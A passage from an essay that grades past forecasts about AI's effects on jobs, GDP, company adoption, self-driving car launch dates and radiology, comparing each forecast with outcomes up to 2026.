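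| 2025 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The totals in the table don't reliably show how employers' expectations changed, because the editions cover different employers, occupations and lengths of time. The NZ Herald nevertheless compared the 2018 and 2020 totals and quoted the conclusion that "the rate of job destruction has gone up". The 2018 total left out farming, while farmworkers account for 35 million of the new jobs in the 2025 edition, mostly because of the green transition. Employers in 2025 attributed only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing.

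### Why nobody can check a count of displaced jobs

Like the answers to Pew's 2014 question about jobs, the Forum's totals are hard to check because no official statistic separates jobs lost to technology from other job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts around 20 million layoffs and discharges in a typical year in the United States alone, but it doesn't record whether software, a competitor or a recession caused them. Technology could displace 75 million workers worldwide over four years, or half that number, and the official figures would not show which.

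Total employment can't show whether the Forum's forecasts were right either, because the pandemic destroyed far more jobs in 2020 than the Forum had predicted in 2016. Its forecast job totals for 2020, 2022 and 2025 are all too vague to score.

Gartner's *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017) predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. The difference of half a million is less than 0.02% of a world workforce of more than three billion. No employment survey could detect a change that small, so this forecast is also too vague to score.

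Gartner added that in 2021 AI would generate $2.9 trillion in "business value" and save 6.2 billion hours of work. At 2,000 hours a year, those hours are the work of about 3.1 million full-time employees. The value comes to more than $900,000 per employee, so nearly all of it must come from something other than the saved time, and Gartner didn't say what.

The more modest predictions in the press release are better. Gartner correctly predicted that retailers' efforts to replace sales staff with AI would fail through 2022, though a forecaster who expected no change would have said the same. It also predicted that by 2022 one in five workers with mostly non-routine jobs would "rely on AI", which is again too vague to score. The prediction probably came true if it counts software that picks out the most important emails, an example given by a Gartner analyst. If relying on AI means knowingly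 using it every day, the prediction failed by a wide margin. Even in 2026, only 16% of American employees said they used AI at work daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

### Half of all tasks by 2025

In 2018 machines did 29% of the work, measured in tasks, at companies surveyed by the World Economic Forum, which predicted that machines would do more than half by 2025. In 2020 the Forum reported that this forecast still held, and that it expected humans and machines to do equal shares of the work in 2025.

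In 2020, employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected machines to perform 47% of business tasks within five years. By 2023 the share was 34%, one point higher than in 2020, and the Forum acknowledged that this pace contradicted the forecast. It published the new forecast, 42% by 2027, next to the old one. In the same summary, it gave new job totals without comparing its earlier job forecasts with what had happened.

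For the 2025 edition, the Forum changed the question so that employers could say people and technology did a task together. Employers said 47% of tasks were done mainly by humans, 22% mainly by technology and 30% by both. If we divide the shared tasks equally, machines did about 37% of the work. The 2018 forecast holds only if we count every shared task as machine work. The survey took place shortly before the forecast's deadline, but employers expected the three categories to become roughly equal only by 2030. If we again divide the shared tasks equally, machines would do half of the work by then, about five years later than forecast.

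The forecast was wrong. Executives expected their companies to automate much faster than executives later thought they had. These percentages are executives' impressions, and a "task" has no standard size, so they are weak evidence of how much work machines do. They are stronger evidence of executives' foresight, because the same kind of people made the forecast and judged the result.

### McKinsey's range, from almost nobody to 800 million

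McKinsey's researchers divided jobs into activities rather than starting from employers' plans. They judged which activities existing technology could perform, then applied scenarios for how fast companies would adopt it. In 2017 they estimated that automation would displace about 400 million workers, or 15% of the global workforce, by 2030 if adoption was in the middle of their range. According to Quartz's *Companies should help you retrain when you're automated out of a job*, the estimates ranged from almost nobody if adoption was slow to 800 million if it was very rapid.

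A simplified version of the calculation shows where such a wide range comes from. McKinsey had estimated that existing technology could in principle automate about half of the hours people work. With 2.7 billion workers, and companies adopting 30% of what is possible by 2030, the result is

2.7 billion × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 400 million

A simple calculation gives about 800 million displaced workers at 60% adoption and none at zero adoption, whereas McKinsey's own model works activity by activity and country by country. The detailed study of tasks sets the upper limit, but the adoption rate determines where in the range the estimate falls, and McKinsey knew least about that rate.

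McKinsey's forecast for 2030 is too vague to score, and waiting four more years won't help much, because almost any outcome would fall within its range and nobody counts displaced workers. News coverage often gave only the top of the range, as in the BBC headline "Robot automation will 'take 800 million jobs by 2030'". McKinsey also estimated from past experience that 8% or 9% of the 2030 workforce would be in new kinds of jobs that nobody could yet foresee.

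### How many companies use AI

Adoption is easier to measure than displacement, though estimates vary enormously with the question asked. In 2018 a McKinsey simulation suggested that about 70% of companies would have adopted at least one type of AI by 2030. Adoption appears to have passed that level five years early. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that by 2025, 88% of respondents to the firm's survey said their organisations used AI.

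The Census Bureau's surveys show much lower adoption. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, most of them small, and counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one business each. McKinsey's respondents choose to take part, and many work for large companies. The forecast's deadline has not yet arrived, but the 70% has already come true if "companies" means big international ones. If it means all companies, the United States is still far below that level.

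Adoption rates reported in surveys like McKinsey's can also change faster than actual adoption. In McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, 60% of retail respondents said their companies had built AI into at least one part of the business, 35 percentage points more than in 2018. Retailers are unlikely to have more than doubled their use of AI in one year, so much of the jump probably came from changes in who answered and what they counted as AI.

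Gartner's forecast for large companies did better. *Smart Machines Will Enter Mainstream Adoption By 2021* (2016) predicted that 30% of them would adopt "smart machines", a term that included AI and machine learning. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 28% of the union's large companies used AI in 2021. That figure covers only the EU, but it is close enough to count the forecast as right.

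Using AI somewhere in a company is a weak measure of adoption. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only 7% of respondents said their organisations had fully scaled it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. The forecasts of adoption were therefore more accurate than those of what adoption would achieve.

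### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The best-known growth forecast came from PwC, which predicted in 2017 that AI would make world output 14% higher in 2030 (reported by Chainey, 2017). The gain of $15.7 trillion would be more than the combined output of China and India at the time. Consulting.us' *AI set to add potential $15.7 trillion to global economy* (2019) attributes $6.6 trillion of the gain to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more because AI would make products better and more personalized.

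The larger part depends on ratings by specialists in each industry. According to PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, they rated possible uses of AI from 1 to 5 for how much they could improve quality, consistency and personalisation, how much time they could save consumers, and whether the necessary data existed. PwC weighted the ratings to estimate the effect on consumption, and produced its results with a model of the world economy that covers 57 sectors and the trade between 140 countries. The model can be used to estimate how a change in demand for cars affects steelmakers, but it doesn't test whether the specialists' ratings were accurate.

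PwC measured the gain from AI against a baseline in which technology improves at its average historical rate. It also acknowledged that AI might only keep growth at that rate as the gains from older technologies fade. In that case, the world could get the full benefit of AI and grow no faster than usual. The forecast compares the real world of 2030 with a hypothetical one without AI, so no growth figure can prove it wrong, and it is too vague to score.

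Whether the American figures look like the early part of such a boom depends on the baseline. A gain of 14% between 2017 and 2030 is about 1% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s, so measured against the long-run average, there is no extra 1% a year to attribute to AI. But the average between 2007 and 2019 was only about 1.5%. Measured against those years, growth is roughly half a percentage point higher, and AI could be one of several causes.

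Building data centres adds to output even if nobody ever uses them, so the boom in AI investment is weak evidence of higher productivity or better products, the two sources of the gain PwC forecast. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the rising stock market, he put the gain at about 0.6%. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

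PwC's forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 14% by 2030 now looks very unlikely to come true. If 0.6% were AI's entire contribution so far, and the United States were typical of the world, AI would have to add more than 3% a year until 2030 to reach 14%. GDP misses some benefits, such as the value people get from free chatbots, and models have improved so quickly in 2026 that their economic effects may lag well behind. But benefits outside GDP or after 2030 wouldn't count toward the forecast.

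### Scenarios, forecasts and sales

In answer to this kind of criticism, PwC describes its result as the potential "size of the economic prize" and not a direct estimate of future growth. The Forum likewise wrote in its 2018 report that its findings were "not foregone conclusions". The distinction between a scenario and a forecast is legitimate, because a scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, and a company may sensibly prepare for several at once. PwC's more recent project, *Value in motion*, has three scenarios, including one in which societies coordinate their use of technology and their response to climate change.

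A scenario should be stated with its condition, so that readers can later check whether the condition was met. "If companies adopt 60% of what is possible, 800 million people will lose their jobs" can be compared with the actual rate of adoption, at least in principle, but this isn't possible when the claim is shortened to "800 million jobs by 2030". The publishers often dropped the conditions themselves. The Forum wrote in its press release that more than half of all tasks "will be performed by machines", and Gartner wrote in its title that AI "will create" more jobs than it eliminated, so readers were entitled to treat both as forecasts.

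The publishers also had a commercial interest in the subject. Gartner warned that "robo-employees will become a competitive necessity" and told clients where to find the full report. McKinsey and PwC advise companies on adopting AI. The Forum concluded from its 2016 survey that companies urgently needed to retrain their workers. It ran the survey with support from the staffing companies Adecco and ManpowerGroup and the human resources consultancy Mercer. Forecasts of large effects help this kind of business, because clients seek advice on both threats and opportunities.

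Forecasters with a commercial motive can still be accurate, and Gartner's adoption forecast was close. But the clearest miss, the Forum's forecast for tasks, erred in the direction one would expect from the incentives. The companies that answered the survey may have had a similar bias. A head of human resources who tells the Forum that the firm will automate half its work by 2025 is describing a plan, and plans seldom allow for the budget cuts, failed software projects and management changes that delay them.

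## Company deadlines and press forecasts for self-driving vehicles

A launch date for a driverless car is much easier to check than a forecast about "tasks", because the public either can or can't ride in one on that date. Between 2015 and 2019, companies, analysts and journalists gave many such dates, mostly in 2020 or 2021.

### What they promised

On 16 August 2016 Ford announced plans for a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" that would carry paying passengers in 2021, The Machinist reported. A level 4 car, as defined by the engineering society SAE International, does all the driving itself, but only under certain conditions, such as within one city. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the car would be used for ride-hailing and have no steering wheel or pedals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*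 reported that BMW and Volvo also chose 2021 and that nearly three dozen companies were developing the technology.

A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made two bolder predictions. He wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". Kokalitcheva reported in *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities* (2016) that he also expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major American cities by 2025.

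Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known promise at an event for investors on 22 April 2019. Big Think quoted him as saying "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". A software update would turn cars that customers already owned into these driverless taxis, and the owners would share the fares with Tesla.

Analysts and journalists made the largest forecasts. Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and Juniper Research predicted 20 million by 2025, according to *There Will Be 20 Million Self-Driving Cars On the Road by 2025* (Clifford, 2015). In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval, Americans would travel 95% of their car miles in driverless electric cars owned by fleets. The Los Angeles Times warned in a 2016 headline that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers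 within a decade.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: high-volume driverless car | 2021 | Never launched; Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Wrong |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides driverless | 2021 | Almost none | Wrong |
| Zimmer: city car ownership all but ends | 2025 | Most households still own a car in almost every big American city except New York | Wrong |
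| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020, and roughly a thousand six years later | Wrong |
| Business Insider: 10 million self-driving cars | 2020 | Probably reached if driver assistance counts | Partly right |
| Juniper: 20 million autonomous vehicles | 2025 | Fewer than 10,000 driverless cars, so at least 2,000 times too high | Wrong |
| RethinkX: 95% of passenger miles | 2030 | Less than 0.01% in 2026 | Not yet due |
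| Los Angeles Times: 1.7 million truckers replaced | 2026 | More truckers than in 2016 | Wrong |

*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, in the state by late November 2026, and that riders had seen 518 of them. Tesla also uses some of its ordinary cars as robotaxis, but far too few to close the 900-to-one gap between Musk's forecast and the number of registered Cybercabs. Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* reports that Musk warned regulators wouldn't approve the service everywhere, but was confident of approval "somewhere, literally next year". Regulation doesn't explain the miss, since Arizona let Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry the public without a driver in 2020.

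Business Insider's forecast did better because it defined self-driving cars broadly. Its summary, reprinted in Georgetown Watch's *10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020* (2016), counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with "limited or no driver interaction". By 2020 carmakers had sold millions of cars that could keep their lane and their distance on a motorway while the driver watched, so the total of 10 million is plausible. But most readers of the headline would have imagined cars without a driver, and there were fewer than a thousand of those. Business Insider also predicted that cars able to handle every situation on the road would appear in 2019, but they still don't exist.

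RethinkX's forecast has four years left to run but is almost certain to fail. Waymo drove roughly 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 200 million a year, which is about 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive annually. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If it kept growing at that rate until the end of 2030, its share would reach about 2%. Its share of passenger miles would be lower, because its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). RethinkX could argue that its ten-year period starts only when regulators approve driverless cars nationwide, but the forecast would then have no fixed end date.

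### The driverless cars that did arrive

The company deadlines were wrong, but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, more than a year before Ford's deadline ran out. A prediction that a level 4 taxi would exist somewhere by 2021 would have been right. Ford's prediction was wrong because it specified a "high-volume" vehicle.

Waymo's service later grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was open in 14 cities, Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It was then giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, by Hubbard's count. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October.

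The evidence on safety is also good. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver and about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%. The company chose the comparison itself and had to make several adjustments, such as adding an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police.

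The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kind of crashes people normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but that in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only crashes with injuries, and the company adjusts the human rate to match the streets where its cars drive most.

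Tesla is years behind. It began a trial in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff in the cars, and Musk planned to have 500 cars there by the end of that year. China's National Business Daily reported that only about 20 were running without supervision in June 2026 (刘, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, 2026). The pace then picked up, and Tesla announced in September that it had passed a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Waymo had still driven about 270 times as far.

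Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021. Such a car reached the public about four years after that date, in September 2025, when Amazon's company Zoox opened its service in Las Vegas. Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin a year after Zoox. On the same day, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit to examine how Tesla had certified a car with no brake pedal or mirrors, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

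Some sceptics were too pessimistic. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up would not reach a major American city before 2032, but Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. He was off by eight years, more than the industry was on Ford's date, although it is arguable whether Waymo's service fully qualifies, because humans help its cars remotely.

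### Why the dates slipped

Demonstrations of self-driving cars are misleading because most driving is routine. A car can drive for hours through ordinary traffic and still fail when a police officer waves it through a red light or a hose lies across the road. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet encounters some every day. A human driver can usually improvise, so a company that removes the driver needs either software that can handle these situations or a person elsewhere who can help.

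When a Waymo car's software can't settle on a safe action, the car sends a request for remote assistance to a worker in an operations centre, who can suggest what to do but doesn't steer (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops involving such help, about four for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. Some of these stops may not have needed it, and Waymo pointed out in a filing to the state regulator that nobody can tell for certain without reviewing each stop whether the car could have continued alone. Still, a private owner who sleeps in the back of a self-driving car also needs someone on call, which the forecasts of 2016 seldom mentioned.

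Proving that a car is safe also takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *n* million miles would be

P(no deaths) = e^(−0.0109 × n)

A company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a death rate per mile no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Waymo reached a similar distance only in mid-2026. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence sooner, but even comparisons based on them needed millions of miles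 and a service already on the road.

Companies could not launch self-driving services everywhere at once, because they had to arrange maps, depots, permits and staff city by city. Musk's promise had sounded possible because a software update can reach a million cars overnight. Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars run only on roads the company has mapped in advance, and each new area may also need permission. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, and the company said it would enter them gradually. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months that year.

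A single accident can halt a company's driverless service. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the victim about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because Cruise had lost regulators' trust by failing to tell them plainly about the dragging. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later.

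### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across roughly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

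At some junctions, though, the cars asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In the December outage, many cars sent requests at once, and the resulting backlog left them standing in the road. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Some accounts reported this as 1,500 separate cars, but one car can stop several times. For comparison, a larger fleet across all of California averaged about 1,760 stops with remote help, of any length, per day in the third quarter of 2026.

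Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is enough when requests for help arrive independently, since few cars need it at once. But all the cars run the same software, so a change in conditions that makes one car request help will make nearby cars request it too. Human drivers also got stuck that night, and trains stopped running, but drivers didn't have to wait for the same few dozen operators.

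The backlog also affected emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo suspended the service and sent the fleet back to its depots in stages.

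Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called it an "operational management failure" in Fortune's report. The description fits because the driving software mostly did what Waymo had designed it to do, but there were too few people to answer requests and phones. A demonstration with ten cars could not have revealed the shortage. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, raised a more basic objection in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He argues that a car qualifies as level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help, and that a busy traffic lane is not a safe place to wait.

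Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a power outage, so its cars don't need to ask for help at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should prevent the same failure from happening again, but it doesn't show what would happen in an earthquake that also brought down the phone network. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. The December outage led to new software and more staff, and gave regulators a reason to examine remote assistance more closely. Each of these takes time that a forecast based on a successful test drive would leave out.

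### Truck and taxi drivers

The Los Angeles Times wrote that robots "could" replace 1.7 million truckers, but the number of truckers has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.70 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in May 2016 and 2.07 million in May 2024, a rise of 21%. The forecast also fails as a claim about capability, since no company has trucks that could do the work of 1.7 million drivers.

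Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. It aimed to have a fleet of hundreds by the end of 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would be able to drive trucks by 2027, which now looks reasonable for some motorways but too early for the whole job. Truckers also back into cramped loading bays, secure their cargo and deal with breakdowns, and people would still have to do that work if trucks could drive themselves only on motorways.

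Taxi drivers face more direct competition, but only in some cities. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of about 4,500 drivers, although some passengers might otherwise have walked, driven or stayed at home. That could hurt drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles without showing up in national statistics, which are poor anyway because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed. The market as a whole has grown, since Uber alone had 3.9 million drivers and couriers worldwide at the end of 2018 and more than 8 million in 2025.

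The drivers who protested outside the hearing on the power cut had good reason to worry about the next few years. But trucking grew as an occupation in the decade after 2016, and anyone who avoided it that year because of the headlines missed that growth.

### What an early announcement is worth

Musk made the promise when investors doubted that Tesla could meet its production goals or stop losing money, as Reisinger noted in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event* (2019). Less than two weeks later, the company raised about $2.7 billion from investors. The promise also helped to sell cars, because Tesla estimated that an owner could make $30,000 a year from a robotaxi. When asked about some of the figures on the slides, Musk answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

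Ford had other reasons to set a date. The same day, it said it would double its Silicon Valley staff and invest $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors (Electrek, 2016). Engineers and partners are more likely to join a company with a launch date. BMW and Volvo were naming 2021, so a carmaker that said 2030 would have looked behind. A public deadline can also push a company's own staff to work faster. These incentives give even honest executives a reason to announce the earliest date they can defend.

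A company that misses its announced date loses much less than it gained by announcing it, because by then it has already raised the money and hired the engineers. Elon Musk said in 2019 that the one fair criticism of Tesla's promises was that "sometimes they're not on time".

Waymo, which has delivered far more, also sets optimistic targets. In December 2025 it hoped to operate in more than two dozen cities by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and by September 2026 it had reached 14. It also reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year, double the number it had in October. Tesla's current target is much easier to meet than the promise Musk made in 2019. The company plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026, in what it describes as a "small" pilot, according to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

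## Predictions about doctors and medical AI, against clinical practice

Carmakers missed their dates largely because their software couldn't yet do the whole job. In radiology, which diagnoses disease from X-rays and other scans, software could do parts of the job early, but hospitals still ran short of radiologists. Many of Pew's experts were hopeful about health in 2018, and forecasters made some of their most confident predictions about it.

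### Stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Toronto, told a machine learning conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton also said "It might be ten years", a qualification that most retellings omit but Mukherjee's *AI versus MD* (2017) includes. The deadlines were therefore late 2021 and late 2026.

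The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling, and none of the other AI researchers on stage objected to it. Gans later separated Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depends on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order, and who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. The two need separate grades because the prediction is about what AI can do, while the advice implies a claim about employment.

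Two American physicians made a similar forecast that September in the New England Journal of Medicine. Machine learning "will displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", wrote Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016), in *Predicting the Future*, on a timescale of "years, not decades". (Anatomical pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples.)

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, disagreed. He told a radiology meeting in November 2017 that AI was here to stay and so were radiologists, according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017). In his 2019 editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, he predicted, "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

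### Does AI read scans better than radiologists?

If "do better than radiologists" means beating them at one task, Hinton's prediction came true four years early. CheXNet, a 2017 program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia is also expected to notice a broken rib. Langlotz pointed out in 2019 that a catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, most of them rare. In *Premature Autopsy*, Robert Wachter describes a demonstration in which a program found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone the company hadn't trained it on.

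Running many such programs at once also produces many false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 100 detectors, each of which raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients, independently of the others. A healthy patient's scan will set off five alarms on average, and someone has to check them. The chance that a scan sets off none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The programs also did worse on scans from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment. Developers also often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data, so the programs are trained least on the scans that doctors find hardest. Obermeyer and Emanuel had warned in 2016 that only tests on truly independent data would expose this sort of failure.

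They were less careful about mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to screen for breast cancer. They wrote that algorithms could already replace the second radiologist who checks each one, and cited a 2008 trial of an older technology, computer-aided detection. By 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms, encouraged by an extra $7 from the government for each. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, the clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who had the software's prompts identified about half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without them identified 68%. Many of the specialists with prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer.

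Newer software has done much better in a randomised trial. Swedish researchers assigned about 80,000 women either to the usual two radiologists or to AI followed by one radiologist, with a second added only if the AI found something suspicious. Wachter reports that AI-supported screening detected 20% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with few false alarms in either group. The full results, published in 2026, showed no increase in cancers found between screenings, which suggests that the new method was not missing dangerous tumours.

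This result bears out Obermeyer and Emanuel's claim that AI could replace the second reader, about seven years after they said it was already possible. It doesn't test Hinton's claim, because a radiologist still looked at every image. Removing one of the two readers from every scan would cut readings by 50%, so a 44% cut is close to the most this design allows.

The best evidence for Hinton's prediction came in September 2026, two months before the ten-year deadline, when Alibaba's research institute and Chinese hospitals published DAMO RADAR, a model for abdominal CT scans, in *Science*. Its developers trained it on scans and radiologists' reports on them, matching each organ to the sentences that described it, so nobody had to label the images by hand. They tested it on 146 conditions in 18 organs. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists in a comparison, according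 to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

Across nearly 40,000 examinations, the model had an AUC of 0.913. This means that if you pick one patient with a condition and one without it, the model gives the higher score to the patient who has it about 91% of the time. That is a good result for so many conditions, but it doesn't mean the model is right about 91% of patients, and most alarms for a rare disease could still be false.

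The prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years was wrong, because in 2021 it beat them only at isolated tasks. The ten-year version is partly right, because a single model now outperforms most radiologists at one of the most complicated common scans. But no one has shown that a model can do this across everything radiologists read, or while working unsupervised in a hospital.

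### What happened to the jobs

American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Mousa. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $571,000 for the same year, presumably from a different survey. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the decade, so the real increase was about 9% on Mousa's figures.

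*NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This example has become popular, but Mayo is unusually large and rich. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) reports that the number of radiologists nationally has been "relatively static", while the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in ten years. Demand has grown faster than supply, which has caused a shortage of radiologists.

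Some of the evidence used against Hinton's prediction about radiologists concerns other jobs. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hinton hadn't said anything about technologists, who operate the scanners.

The employment claim was wrong at both deadlines. Medical students seem to have taken it seriously for a while. According to Wachter, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, because many thought the career too risky. Other graduates can take the remaining places, so this shows that the field became less popular more than that it lost radiologists. By 2024, the number of American students choosing radiology had nearly doubled.

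Following Hinton's advice exactly would have worsened the shortage of radiologists. A doctor who finished medical school in 2017 needed five more years to qualify as a radiologist, so the first missing class would have been that of 2022. By 2026 the country would have lost five classes of a little over 1,000 people each, equal to more than one in eight of the roughly 37,500 radiologists it had in 2023.

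Obermeyer and Emanuel predicted that AI would displace much of radiologists' work, which is a weaker claim than that it would displace radiologists. They expected this in "years, not decades". They also wrote that a slower change, in diagnosis generally, would come "over the next decade", so they must have expected the change in radiology before 2026. AI had not displaced much of radiologists' work by then, so the forecast was wrong.

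Obermeyer and Emanuel did better on programs that estimate a patient's prognosis. They expected these to come into use within five years, with proper testing only several years later, and they were right that use would come that soon and before testing. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using software that warned when patients were about to deteriorate. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan checked one widely used program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of the cases.

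### Why better image reading didn't cut jobs

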